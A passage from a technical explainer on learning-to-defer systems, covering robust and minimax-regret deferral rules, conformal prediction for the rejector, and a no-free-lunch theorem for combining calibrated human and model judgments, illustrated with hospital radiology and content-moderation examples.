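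In the three-type example, the estimated gain is 7.7 points, with 2.7 from type 2 and 5 from type 3. With 50 records of each type, a ball needs a radius of about 7 points to contain the true profile with 95% confidence, so the worst-case rule defers both types. Separate intervals built from the same records, with the same joint confidence, would put the reviewer's lower bound on type 2 at about 78%, and the rule would then leave those cases with the model.

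A Kullback–Leibler ball spreads the shortfall across types. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* notes that the worst case in such a ball has a closed form called *exponential tilting*, which multiplies the probability of each outcome by a factor that grows exponentially with its loss. If only the reviewer can vary, tilting divides the odds of a right answer by the same factor on every type that the rule defers in full. Halving the odds in the example lowers the reviewer's accuracy from 88% to 79% on type 2 and from 75% to 60% on type 3. She loses more accuracy on the type where she was already less reliable, which seems a more natural picture of a bad month than a shortfall concentrated on one type.

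When almost every input is unique, a Kullback–Leibler ball centred on recorded cases contains only distributions over those cases, so it can't represent an X-ray unlike any in the archive. The *Wasserstein distance* measures how much probability has to move and how far, so a Wasserstein ball can include new X-rays that resemble recorded ones. But the designer must define a distance between X-rays under which the reviewer's accuracy changes gradually, which is hard.

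Balls of this kind appear in work on models that may decline to answer. *Rejection via Learning Density Ratios* constructs an idealized distribution using a family of divergences that includes Kullback–Leibler, and rejects a case based on the ratio of its density under that distribution to its density under the data distribution. Rejecting a case means withholding the model's prediction, so the method doesn't need an error profile for whoever handles the case afterwards.

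### Conformal prediction for the rejector

*Conformal prediction* turns a model's outputs into sets of possible answers that contain the truth with a stated probability. The designer sets aside some labelled cases and scores each one by how badly the model fits it, for example as 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the true label. For 90% coverage with 99 cases, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. The set for a new case contains every label that scores no higher than the threshold. If the new case is exchangeable with the other 99, its true label has at least a 90% chance of being in the set. This guarantee follows from the same ranking argument that gave 1/20 for the next reviewer, applied to cases instead of reviewers.

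In *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction*, Fang and Nalisnick (2026) apply conformal prediction to the rejector, because a poorly fitted rejector can undermine the deferral system. Their rejector can output a set or an interval instead of a single "defer" or "don't defer". A set that contains both options means the rejector is too uncertain to choose. They use this uncertainty for selective prediction, in which the system commits to a decision only on some cases, and report safer decisions on tasks from image classification to hate speech. In the workshop version, they tested abstention and a consensus prediction on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and found improvements over the usual method.

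The coverage guarantee applies to individual cases, unlike that of an interval for the error profile. Each record shows only whether the reviewer was right on a film, not the probability that she would be. Suppose she is right on 88% of type 2 cases and nothing in the input distinguishes the cases she will get wrong. A 95% set for the outcome must then include "wrong" on more than half of those cases, even if the designer knows the 88% exactly. More records narrow an interval for her accuracy, but they don't reduce the variation from case to case. A conformal set for the rejector can therefore help flag doubtful assignments, but it can't simply replace $U$ in the worst-case formula.

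Coverage is also an average over all cases, including those on which the system makes no commitment. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, study two-label classifiers that accept a prediction if the conformal set contains exactly one label and reject it if the set is empty or contains both. A set with both labels always contains the correct one. If coverage is 90%, half of all cases get both labels and none get an empty set, then all the errors fall in the other half, and 20% of the accepted predictions are wrong. In that case, a hospital that read "90% coverage" as "90% of the accepted assignments are right" would underestimate the error rate by half.

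The sets are also only as informative as the estimated probabilities behind them. Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2023), in *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, compared two ways of training a rejector to estimate each reviewer's chance of being right. One extends Mozannar and Sontag's method and ties the reviewers' estimates together, so an error about one reviewer can spread to the others, and an estimate can exceed 1. The other, one-vs-all, estimates separately whether each reviewer will be right. With 4 to 20 simulated reviewers on CIFAR-10, the average gap between estimated and actual accuracy was about 4.5 percentage points for the tied version and 2 for one-vs-all. In another simulation, one reviewer guessed at random while three colleagues improved, and the tied version's error about the guesser grew almost in step with the colleagues' accuracy. A designer who built intervals around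 those estimates would centre the guesser's interval too high, even though the guesser is the reviewer who most needs a low bound.

Verma and colleagues also use conformal prediction to choose a set of reviewers for each deferred case, aiming to include the best one with probability at least $1-\alpha$. They tested this with ten simulated reviewers and $\alpha=0.1$. Some reviewers always knew the answer for the class in question, and the rest were either always wrong or right only by chance. A simple scoring method produced sets that were much too large, because it could not distinguish lucky guesses in the calibration data from knowledge. A regularized version came close to the right size. When only one or two reviewers knew the answer, a majority vote over the conformal set gave a team accuracy of about 90%, while a vote of the five highest-ranked reviewers stayed below 80%. With three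 or more knowledgeable reviewers, the two methods did equally well. Voting is a sensible use of such a set if reviewers' time costs little, but the worst-case rule is meant for a different problem, in which the choice must be made before anyone knows who will be on duty.

*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) needs less from the records. Its system keeps the model's answer if the conformal set contains only one label and otherwise picks a reviewer from a pool. It uses each reviewer's past answers and the true labels to estimate which labels that person confuses. The reviewers' records can differ in size and source, but they must all be exchangeable with the cases the system will face. A new non-conformity score doesn't remove that condition, and *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* (2024) lists as a common misconception the belief that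 the score makes conformal prediction robust to changes in the data.

### What more records cannot settle

With a few broad case types, a designer can make every interval as narrow as she likes by collecting enough data. The remaining error then comes from differences between cases of the same type. Nalisnick and colleagues consider a rejector that sorts cases into groups and is given the reviewer's exact average accuracy in each group. They prove that, ties aside, this rejector is optimal if and only if no group mixes cases that the reviewer should take with cases that the model should take. Giving the rejector the model's output as an input helps, because the groups then separate cases on which the model's confidence differs.

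The more specialized the reviewer's knowledge, the finer the groups have to be. Each extra group needs its own records, which increases the total sample size required. Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy within groups is hard to verify even for modestly fine divisions. They also point out that a rejector that modeled a reviewer's knowledge in enough detail might capture so much of it that the reviewer became unnecessary.

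More training examples can't make up for information that the rejector can't observe. The best available rule uses the reviewer's accuracy averaged over that hidden information. It matches the ideal rule only if, for each input, the hidden information never changes whether the model or the reviewer is more accurate. The bedside films in the invented hospital fail this condition, because the radiologist is more accurate than the model only when an earlier film exists. Deferring all the bedside films scores 88%, while deferring only those of patients with an earlier film would score 89.75%. Nalisnick and colleagues suggest that combining the model's and the reviewer's predictions suits such situations better than choosing between them, but then a human has to read every film.

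Hidden information also makes a narrow interval dangerous. With 10,000 bedside records, the margin of error around 88% is about 0.6 points, but the transfers described earlier would still lower the radiologist's accuracy to 79%, far outside the interval. To account for this, the designer can let the share of patients with an earlier film range from 20% to 65% and compute the accuracy at each end, which gives an interval from 79% to 88%. The width of this interval comes from a judgment about future patients, so more records of past patients don't narrow it.

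Recorded answers can also mislead if the archive stores only a verdict on who should have taken each case. Charusaie and Samadi show that these deferral labels don't determine the best rule, because two different true distributions can produce the same labels. Suppose an archive marks a case "defer" if the reviewer was right and the model wrong, and that this happens in 10% of cases at each of two hospitals. The model is right and the reviewer wrong in 5% of cases at the first hospital, so the reviewer is more accurate there, and in 15% at the second, where the model is more accurate. The archive therefore needs to keep both the model's and the reviewer's answers.

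The accuracy estimate also depends on how cases got into the archive. Suppose the radiologist is right on 94% of straightforward bedside films and 79% of difficult ones, and that 40% are difficult, so her overall accuracy is 88%. If technicians send her only the difficult ones, her measured accuracy will converge on 79%, and the worst-case rule will keep all bedside films with the model. A longer record will make this wrong estimate look more certain. If the technicians noted the difficulty of each film and she also read some straightforward ones, the hospital can reweight her results to match the full caseload. Otherwise, it can send her a random sample of bedside films, whatever the current rule recommends, and estimate her accuracy from those alone.

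## What the size and shape of the set cost

In the example with three equally common case types, intervals of 10 points either side of the estimates stop the worst-case rule from deferring type 2. If the estimates are right, the rule scores 83.3%, compared with 86.0% for the tailored rule. This loss of 2.7 points is called the *price of robustness*, a term from Bertsimas and Sim's 2004 paper on robust optimization, *The Price of Robustness*. The loss depends on how far the set extends from the estimates and which combinations of errors it allows.

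### A wider box

| Half-width of every interval | Types deferred | Guaranteed accuracy | Accuracy if the estimates are right | Price of robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 2 and 3 | 82.7% | 86.0% | 0 |
| 10 points | 3 | 80.0% | 83.3% | 2.7 points |
| 20 points | None | 78.3% | 78.3% | 7.7 points |

The reviewer's estimated lead over the model is 8 points on type 2 and 15 points on type 3, so the rule stops deferring each type once the half-width passes that lead. Beyond 15 points, the hospital is back to using the model alone and loses everything the reviewer could add.

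The guarantee falls gradually as the box grows, but the accuracy lost when the estimate is right rises in jumps. At a half-width of 8 points, the bottom of the reviewer's interval on type 2 is 80%, the same as the model's accuracy, so the guarantee is the same whoever takes those cases. If the estimate is right, however, keeping them with the model gives up the reviewer's 8-point lead on a third of the caseload, which lowers overall accuracy by 2.7 points. A half-width of 7.9 points avoids this loss because the reviewer takes the cases, while 8.1 points incurs all of it because the model keeps them. A designer whose interval ends close to the model's accuracy should check whether she trusts that endpoint to within a fraction of a point.

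A few dozen more records of each type can make the same difference. The loss is 7.7 points with 30 records of each type, 2.7 with 50 and zero with 80, if the measured accuracies match the estimates and all three lower bounds hold jointly with 95% confidence.

These figures assume that the model was trained on every type of case. Many deferral methods train the model and the rejector together, which allows the model to be less accurate on the cases it is likely to defer. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, object that this "trades off robustness for specialization", since the model can't reliably decide those cases if the reviewers become unavailable. Joint training can also weaken the worst-case rule's guarantee. Suppose it lowers the model's accuracy on type 2 from 80% to 70%. The rule with 10-point intervals would then defer type 2, because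 78% is better than 70%, but its guarantee would drop from 80.0% to 79.3%. Leitão and colleagues suggest training the model first and fitting the assignment rule afterwards, which would keep the model usable as a fallback.

### A limit on the total shortfall

The box allows the reviewer to be 10 points below the estimate on every type at once. A *budget set* instead limits the total shortfall across the three types, say to 10 points. The opponent in the minimax game then does the most damage by putting all 10 points on one type that the rule defers in full, which lowers team accuracy by a third of 10 points. The tailored rule then guarantees 82.7%.

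The total variation ball around the reviewer's profile is a budget set of this kind, with each shortfall weighted by how common the type is. As before, the opponent does the same damage whether the rule defers one type or two, so dropping type 2 would lower the guarantee to 80.0%. The worst-case rule therefore keeps both deferrals and gives up no accuracy if the profile is correct. Once the total allowed shortfall passes 23 points, the sum of the two leads, the rule drops both deferrals together.

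In Bertsimas and Sim's budget sets, each uncertain quantity has its own interval, and a number $\Gamma$, which can be fractional, limits how many quantities can be at their worst ends at once. With 10-point intervals, $\Gamma=1$ gives the 10-point total used above. The rule keeps deferring type 2 until $\Gamma$ reaches 1.8. At $\Gamma=2$ the guarantee is the same as for the full box, because the tailored rule defers only two types and both can be at the bottom of their intervals.

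Budgets help more when there are many types. Suppose a rule defers 20 equally common types, and the reviewer's accuracy on each can deviate from its estimate by up to 10 points either way. If the deviations are independent and as likely to be up as down, the chance that the net shortfall exceeds 11 full deviations is under 5% by Bertsimas and Sim's probability bound, so the designer can plan for a loss of 5.5 points instead of 10.

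Independence is reasonable if the uncertainty comes from small samples, since chance errors in the records for one type are unrelated to those for another. It is not reasonable if the designer is worried about fatigue or a weaker replacement, either of which could lower accuracy on all 20 types. Choosing $\Gamma=11$ would then give a guarantee that fails in the cases it was meant to cover. The designer should therefore choose the shape of the set based on why the estimates are in doubt.

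### When the designer knows only the average

A hospital may have kept a reviewer's overall score without recording the types of case. Suppose it knows only that the reviewer in the example would be right on 84.3% of all cases, the average of the three estimates. The worst-case rule then defers every case to her and guarantees 84.3% accuracy.

Any selective rule guarantees less than deferring everything, because the reviewer's strengths might lie in the cases it doesn't defer to her. Under the tailored rule, which doesn't defer type 1, she could be right on every type 1 case and average only 76.5% on the other two types, which would make team accuracy 82.7%. If the hospital defers only type 3, she could be perfect on types 1 and 2 but right on only 53% of type 3. Team accuracy would then be 76.0%, lower than the model's alone. If the hospital defers everything, the opponent can't lower team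 accuracy by moving her errors from one type to another, because the total stays the same.

The rule for this set defers every case if the reviewer's average accuracy is higher than the model's 78.3%, and none if it is lower. The price of robustness here is 1.7 points, less than for the 10-point box, but the reviewer has to read 50% more cases than under the tailored rule. The known average also has to apply to the full caseload. If the hospital had estimated it from 150 randomly chosen cases, a 95% lower bound would be about 79%. The rule would still defer everything, but the guaranteed accuracy would be less than one point above the model's.

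Combining the known average with the 10-point intervals doesn't bring back selective deferral, because the interval for type 1 still reaches 100%. Selective deferral would return if the hospital also knew that the reviewer's accuracy on type 1 was at most 94%, just below the model's 95%. The tailored rule would then become the worst-case rule and guarantee 84.7%. The upper ends of the intervals have no effect in a box set, but once the average is fixed, limiting how accurate the reviewer can be on one type also limits how inaccurate she can be on the others.

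### Minimizing regret instead

The worst-case rule depends only on how low team accuracy can go. On type 2, it protects against a reviewer who is 2 points worse than the model but gives no weight to the possibility that she is 18 points better. *Minimax regret* accounts for both possibilities because it selects the rule with the smallest maximum regret over the set.

Take one case type on which the model's accuracy is $m$ and the reviewer's is somewhere in $[l,u]$, with $l<m<u$. Suppose the rule defers a random share $d$ of the cases. If the reviewer is at the top of the interval, the hospital should have deferred everything, and its regret is $(1-d)(u-m)$. If she is at the bottom, it should have deferred nothing, and its regret is $d(m-l)$. Raising $d$ lowers the first quantity and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

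$$d=\frac{u-m}{u-l},\qquad\text{with a largest regret of}\quad\frac{(u-m)(m-l)}{u-l}.$$

This is a special case of a formula in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) for dividing patients between two treatments of uncertain benefit. If the model's accuracy is also uncertain, between $a$ and $b$, and neither the model nor the reviewer is sure to be more accurate, Manski's formula gives a deferred share of $(u-a)/[(u-a)+(b-l)]$.

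With 10-point intervals, the rule defers 25% of type 1, 90% of type 2 and all of type 3. It doesn't hedge on type 3 because the reviewer is better than the model at every accuracy in her interval. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) gives the corresponding result for treatments with missing data, where the minimax-regret rule gives everyone the same treatment only if that treatment is at least as good as any alternative whatever the missing data are.

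The designer can solve the problem for each type separately because the box lets the types vary independently. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) makes the same point about groups of patients when the planner may choose any policy and no assumption links the groups. A budget set links the types, so the separate solutions may not be optimal.

| Rule with 10-point intervals | Accuracy if the estimates are right | Lowest accuracy | Largest regret |
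|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case rule: defer type 3 | 83.3% | 80.0% | 7.67 points |
| Tailored rule: defer types 2 and 3 | 86.0% | 79.3% | 2.33 points |
| Minimax regret: defer 25%, 90% and 100% | 85.3% | 78.2% | 1.85 points |

The tailored rule has the smallest worst-case regret of any rule that doesn't randomize. Without randomization, minimizing worst-case regret means deferring when the midpoint of the interval for the reviewer's accuracy is above the model's accuracy, and here the midpoint is the estimate. A hospital that uses this criterion without randomizing therefore makes the same decisions as if it had ignored the uncertainty, unless its intervals are asymmetric around the estimates.

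Randomizing lowers the largest regret by about half a point, but the hospital must send a quarter of type 1 cases to a reviewer it believes is 5 points less accurate than the model. The hospital's lowest possible accuracy also falls just below that of the model alone. Sending these cases to the reviewer is hard to defend to the patients concerned, although it keeps producing records of the reviewer's accuracy on type 1.

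The regret rule is also sensitive to the edge of the set. Suppose one person in the pool might be guessing, so the interval for type 2 ran from 50% to 98%. The deferred share would then fall from 90% to 37.5%. The worst-case rule would defer none of these cases with either interval.

The exact shares depend on how the designer measures regret. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) studies planners who choose a treatment from noisy data and want to minimize average squared regret, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily. Under this criterion, the optimal rule always divides people between the treatments, however narrow the set. The share is a smooth function of the estimated lead divided by its standard error.

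We can also use regret to judge the procedure that turns records into a rule. Manski shows that when a decision depends on sample data, its regret is the probability of choosing wrongly multiplied by the loss from that choice. The table applies this to type 2, where the model is right on 80% of cases and the hospital has 40 of the reviewer's answers.

| Reviewer's true accuracy | Defer if the 95% lower bound reaches 80% | Defer if measured accuracy exceeds 80% |
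|---|---|---|
| 88% | Wrong 53% of the time; regret 4.3 points | Wrong 10% of the time; regret 0.8 points |
| 72% | Wrong 0.6% of the time; regret 0.04 points | Wrong 9% of the time; regret 0.7 points |

The lower-bound procedure is in effect a hypothesis test with the model as the status quo. It almost never defers to a reviewer who is 8 points worse than the model, but it rejects a reviewer who is 8 points better about half the time. Manski criticizes using such tests to choose medical treatments because they treat the two kinds of error unequally and don't account for how much harm each one does. The criticism applies here unless the hospital has a reason to consider deferring to a worse reviewer much more harmful than failing to defer to a better one.

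### The case for averaging over reviewers

A more basic objection is that a designer who can put probabilities on the possible profiles has no use for an uncertainty set. In the formula for team accuracy, each $h_k$ is multiplied by a fixed weight, so the expected accuracy of a rule depends only on the reviewer's expected profile:

$$\mathbb E\big[A(d,h)\big]=A\big(d,\mathbb E[h]\big).$$

The best rule is therefore the tailored rule for the mean. This rule is the best one whether the reviewer is certain to be right on 88% of type 2 cases or is equally likely to be right on 78% or 98%.

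Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024) reach the same conclusion in *Learning to Defer to a Population* for a system that works with reviewers it has never seen. They assume each new reviewer comes at random from the population that supplied the training answers. If the rule can't adapt to the individual, it should use the population's average chance of being right on each input instead of a known reviewer's.

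This is a strong argument, and the example shows how far the worst-case rule can be from a sensible average. A designer who thinks the reviewer's accuracy on type 2 is either 78% or 98% would prefer to keep those cases with the model only if she gave the lower figure a probability of more than 90%, which few people who estimated 88% would do.

Manski replies that decision makers often have no probability distribution they find credible. One reason is that their archive contains selected cases. Leitão and colleagues describe this in fraud detection, where analysts see the purchases on which the model is least confident. They add that analysts' behaviour changes as they learn. Mou and colleagues show that when reviewers learn, the optimal rule depends on the reviewer's current chance of being right, so even a precise average over past years can be the wrong input.

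All of this makes the mean harder to estimate, but the objection only requires the designer to know whether the mean on each type is above or below the model's accuracy, not the full distribution. If every mean she considers plausible for type 2 lies between 83% and 91%, she should defer, even if individual reviewers range from 78% to 98%. When many reviewers will share the work and the goal is a good long-run score, the uncertainty set should contain plausible averages, which usually makes it much smaller than a set of plausible individual accuracies.

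The worst-case designer must also make such judgments. Manski describes the list of possibilities as subjective, though it should rest on credible theory and data. In the three-type example, the decision about type 2 depends on whether the interval extends 7.9 or 8.1 points below the estimate. Someone who can't say whether the reviewer's mean accuracy exceeds 80% is unlikely to know her lowest plausible accuracy to within a fraction of a point.

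One could also challenge the assumption that reviewers arrive at random, since junior staff may work most nights. Suppose some readers in a pool are right on 78% of type 2 cases and others on 98%, and the hospital doesn't know who will take which shifts. Deferring type 2 lowers the overall score only if the weaker readers handle more than 90% of the deferred cases. A rota can be that lopsided, but then the hospital probably knows about it and can use a different rule at night. The challenge is stronger if somebody is steering cases towards the weaker readers. Leitão and colleagues note that fraudsters change their strategies in response to detection systems. If fraudsters learned when the weakest analyst was on duty, the opponent in the minimax game would be real, and the average over past shifts would be a poor guide.

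A third defence of the worst-case rule, that bad outcomes matter more, requires more than high stakes. A hospital may count a missed pneumonia as ten times worse than a false alarm, but the expected cost is still a weighted sum of the reviewer's error probabilities, so it depends only on their means. The means are no longer enough when the hospital has a preference about the team's overall score, for example because it loses a contract if accuracy drops below 80%. Villin and colleagues recommend maximizing the lowest score when falling below some threshold is unacceptable, giving surgical casualties as an example.

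A milder aversion to bad outcomes could also justify keeping type 2 cases with the model, if it were strong enough. Suppose the reviewer is equally likely to be at the bottom or the top of her interval on type 2. Deferring then loses 2 points or gains 18, so the hospital should keep those cases with the model only if a point lost matters more than nine times as much as a point gained. A designer with such preferences could apply them directly by averaging a utility that falls steeply below 80%. Unlike the worst-case rule, this would take account of how probable the bad case is.

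The defence is strongest when a single reviewer will hold the job for years, the evidence about her is indirect, and the organization has promised a minimum standard. It is weak for a large pool of reviewers with a stable rota and good records.

### Evidence from experiments

No published experiment appears to compare a deferral rule fitted to one human reviewer with a rule trained for the worst of several. The closest deferral experiments, by Tailor and colleagues, use only simulated reviewers and compare a rule for the average reviewer with one that adapts to the reviewer on duty.

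In one of their simulations, three reviewers are right 1%, 80% and 95% of the time. In one region of the data the true label is effectively a coin toss, so the model is right half the time. If each reviewer is equally likely to be on duty, deferring that region raises expected accuracy there to 59%, but accuracy falls to 1% when the worst reviewer is on duty. A worst-case rule would leave the region to the model, with 50% accuracy. The adaptive system did better than either policy could by deferring the whole region to the best reviewer and nothing to the worst.

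It did this with a *context set*, a small collection of the current reviewer's past answers with the true labels. Tailor and colleagues suggest that a radiologist could supply one by reading a few old films before a shift. They tested the system on small photographs, traffic signs and skin lesions, with sets of 50 to 140 answers, and replaced half of the ten simulated reviewers after training. The adaptive system's advantage over the average-reviewer rule was larger the more the reviewers' specialities differed. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) also uses context sets, for populations in which each reviewer has labelled only a few cases.

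These results suggest that, if a context set is easy to collect, collecting one is a better use of effort than debating how cautious to be. When a reviewer has no context set, the system still needs a default, and Tailor and colleagues describe two. A version that they fine-tune to each reviewer falls back on the population average, which they call a good starting assumption. Their main version kept almost 99% of cases with the model when the context set was missing, which they call safe. The first default is the Bayesian one, and the second resembles the worst-case rule for a very large uncertainty set, although the network had no worst-case training.

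Villin and colleagues compare worst-case training with training for an even mix of partners, but in games between programs. The table lists three of their training methods and the scores with the partners used in training. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the cooking task, two players prepare and deliver soup in a shared kitchen.

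| Trained for | Dilemma, average | Dilemma, lowest | Cooking, average | Cooking, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An even mix of partners | 8.54 | 2.00 | 209.7 | 96.8 |
| The smallest worst regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 232.0 | 144.3 |
| The highest worst score | 7.69 | 3.00 | 266.9 | 225.3 |

In the dilemma, the worst-case policy's average score was about 10% lower, but its lowest score was 50% higher. Villin and colleagues computed the scores and gradients exactly in this game, so noisy training is unlikely to explain the trade-off. With 512 new partners who resembled the originals, the worst-case policy instead had the higher average, 8.34 against 8.07. That advantage depends on who the new partners are, because the method doesn't guarantee a good average.

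In the cooking task, worst-case training appears to have raised the average by more than a quarter. The objective itself can't explain this gain, because a policy that maximized the average over the training partners would by definition have the highest average. The policies trained on an even mix of partners must have fallen short of their own optimum, perhaps because concentrating on difficult partners makes learning more efficient. Each method had only three training runs, but the advantage carried over to new partners, with an average of 195.7 against 151.4. A large neural rejector might have a similar training shortfall that a worst-case objective could reduce, but a deferral rule over a few broad case types would not, because it can be computed exactly.

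In the dilemma experiment, the worst-case policy trained almost entirely against a partner who always defects, so it never learned how to respond to one who cooperates. Villin and colleagues suggest that another policy could have had the same lowest score and done better with every other partner. A rejector trained only on the weakest reviewer's records could fail in the same way on cases that this reviewer never saw. In their cooking experiments, Villin and colleagues reserved 5% of training for randomly chosen partners, mainly to keep the score estimates for all partners up to date.

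## When a team can be guaranteed to do no worse than one member

A hospital may care less about getting the highest worst-case score than about a guarantee that adding a reviewer won't make decisions worse than the model's alone, whoever the reviewer is. One rule *dominates* another over an uncertainty set if it scores at least as well with every reviewer in the set and better with at least one.

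This guarantee is often easy to make when the designer has an interval for each case type. In the example with three equally common types and 10-point intervals, the worst-case rule and the tailored rule both dominate the model alone, because even their lowest scores exceed its 78.3%.

Neither rule guarantees that the team will do at least as well as the reviewer alone. If she is at the top of every interval, she scores 94.3% alone, while the team scores 86.7% under the worst-case rule and 92.7% under the tailored rule. All three intervals extend above the model's accuracy, so the team is sure to match her only if it defers every case. With 5-point intervals, none extends both above and below the model's accuracy, and the team never scores below the reviewer or the model under the tailored rule.

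These guarantees require some knowledge of the reviewer's accuracy on each type. A designer who lacks it might hope to rely on each party's confidence instead.

### Two calibrated parties

A party's probabilities are *calibrated* if they match how often things happen. Among all the days on which a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains on 70%. If $P(X)$ is the probability that a party gives to case $X$, and $Y$ is 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative one, calibration means

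$$\Pr\big[Y=1\mid P(X)=p\big]=p\quad\text{for every }p\text{ that the party uses.}$$

A calibrated party maximizes its own accuracy by answering "positive" when its probability is above 50% and "negative" when it is below. A combination rule takes every party's probability and returns a single answer. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, call such a rule "reliable" if it is at least as accurate as the least accurate party in every situation where all the parties are calibrated. This is a weak requirement, since a team would normally hope to beat its best member. They prove that a deterministic rule can meet it only by always giving the same party's answer, except when another party is completely certain. Knowing only a reviewer's average accuracy leads to a similar all-or-nothing choice.

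On a hypothetical platform, users flag posts, and a model and a human reviewer each estimate the probability that a flagged post breaks the rules. The model can't tell satire from abuse. The reviewer can, but mistakes unfamiliar slang from a video game for abuse.

| Kind of post | Share of flagged posts | Share that break the rules | Model's probability | Reviewer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
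| Plain abuse | 80% | 95% | 89% | 89% |
| Satire | 10% | 40% | 89% | 40% |
| Gaming slang | 10% | 40% | 40% | 89% |

Both the model and the reviewer are calibrated. In every hundred posts, 90 are abuse or satire. The model gives each of these an 89% chance of breaking the rules, and 80 of them do. The same holds for the reviewer with abuse and slang.

| Rule | Right on abuse | Right on satire | Right on slang | Team accuracy |
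|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the model | 95% | 40% | 60% | 86% |
| Follow the reviewer | 95% | 60% | 40% | 86% |
| Follow whoever is more confident | 95% | 40% | 40% | 84% |
| Remove a post only if both would | 95% | 60% | 60% | 88% |

Following whichever party is more confident (the one whose probability is further from 50%) does worse than always following the model or always following the reviewer. On satire, the model's 89% overrides the reviewer's 40%, although the reviewer has recognized the satire. The 89% is an average over abuse and satire, so it no longer applies once the reviewer has identified a post as satire, and the chance of a violation is then 40%. On slang, the reviewer overrides the model in the same way.

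Deferring whenever the model's confidence is low fails here, as it did for the melanoma screening model. If the platform defers below 80% confidence, it sends the slang to the reviewer, and the team again scores 84%.

### How the proof works

Removing a post only if both parties would remove it scores 88%, the best possible result for anyone who can distinguish the three kinds of post but not the violations within each kind. But the platform can't adopt this rule on the strength of calibration alone. Consider 21 posts on another platform:

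| Number of posts | Truth | Model's probability | Reviewer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Break the rules | 89% | 40% |
| 1 | Harmless | 89% | 0% |
| 12 | Harmless | 0% | 40% |

Both parties are calibrated again. Of the 9 posts the model gives an 89% chance of breaking the rules, 8 do, and of the 20 posts the reviewer gives a 40% chance, 8 do. The model is right on 20 posts and the reviewer on 13. The rule that requires both to agree leaves all the violations up, so it is also right on 13. If we add 21 more posts on which the model and the reviewer swap places, each party is right on 33 of the 42 posts, or 79%, while the agreement rule is right on 26, or 62%. Following the more confident party would get all 42 right.

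When the model gives a post an 89% probability of breaking the rules and the reviewer gives it 40%, the post has a 40% chance of breaking them on the platform with satire but is certain to break them on this one. A fixed rule must give the same answer for such a post on both platforms, and the designer can't tell from calibration which platform she is on.

Peng and colleagues generalize this construction. It works for any rule and any pair of probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 for which the rule's answer contradicts the model. They build a shared group of cases to which the parties assign exactly those probabilities, and make the truth the opposite of the rule's answer. They then give each party a private group where the truth is reversed, which that party alone can't distinguish from the shared group, and size it so that the party's probability is calibrated. In the 21 posts, the 8 violations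 are the shared group, and the private groups are the sets of 1 and 12 harmless posts.

The rule is wrong on the whole shared group. A party that agrees with the rule there is also wrong there, but it is right everywhere else, so it does at least as well as the rule. The model disagrees with the rule there, so it is right on the shared group and wrong only on its own private group. The private group is smaller than the shared group, because the model's best answer for the two together suits the shared group. The model therefore does strictly better than the rule.

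If the rule also contradicts the reviewer somewhere, the same steps produce a second collection of cases on which the reviewer does strictly better than the rule. When the two collections are mixed in equal parts, both parties remain calibrated and the rule does worse than either of them. A rule can avoid this result only if it never contradicts at least one particular party.

Randomization technically avoids the theorem. If the platform tosses a coin for each post to decide whose answer to use, its expected accuracy is the average of the two parties' accuracies. That average always lies between the two, so in expectation the team does no worse than its less accurate member but can't outperform both.

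### When one party is certain

The construction needs probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. When a calibrated party gives a probability of exactly 0% or 100%, it is always right, whatever the other party thinks. A team can therefore follow one party and let the other overrule it only when the other is certain. Peng and colleagues compare this to the automated referees that make line calls in tennis and offside calls in football.

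The gain can be large. Suppose that on the platform with satire and gaming slang, none of the satire or slang breaks the rules. The reviewer then gives satire a 0% chance of breaking them, and the model gives slang a 0% chance. Each alone still scores 86%, but a team that follows either one by default and switches to the other when the other is certain scores 96%.

A probability of 95% or even 99% isn't enough for the theorem, because the few errors may all fall on cases where the other party disagrees, but nearly certain answers can do only a little damage. Suppose a hospital lets its model clear any film with an estimated probability of disease of at most 1%, leaves the rest to the radiologist, and finds that 30% of films qualify. If the model is calibrated, it is wrong on at most 1% of those films, so the team can't score more than 0.3 percentage points below the radiologist alone. Under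 the theorem, the hospital can't promise that the team will never do worse than her, but many hospitals would accept a guarantee that it will never do worse by more than 0.3 points. They would still need to decide whether they can tolerate missing the patients with disease whose films the model clears.

Calibration at such extremes is also hard to check. A model that is wrong on 1% of the films it clears has about a 5% chance of making no mistakes in 300 of them. A clean record on 300 films therefore barely supports an error rate as low as 1%, and it does not support certainty.

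### What can restore a guarantee

Peng and colleagues name two conditions under which combining judgments comes with guarantees. One is that the reviewers' errors are independent. If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. A designer can rarely count on independence between a human and a model, since both tend to struggle with the same cases, such as a blurred film or an ambiguous post.

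Assuming independence when it doesn't hold can reproduce the original failure. Nalisnick and colleagues analyse a method by Kerrigan and colleagues that needs only the model's probability, the human's answer and a table of how often the human gives each answer for each true label. The method combines these with Bayes' rule, assuming that the human's answer and the model's output are independent given the true label. Given the exact figures for the platform with satire and slang, it assigns both kinds of post a 50.4% chance of breaking the rules, when the true figure is 40%. The team would remove them all and score 84%, the same as when it followed the more confident party.

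Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the problem gets worse as the model approaches the best possible predictor. They also prove that such a combination doesn't generally preserve the human's calibration, and they find the same in experiments with people's answers on an image-labelling task. This is partly because the combiner receives a single answer from the human and not the probability behind it. Peng and colleagues' theorem makes the favourable assumption that the reviewer can state calibrated probabilities, which people are typically bad at.

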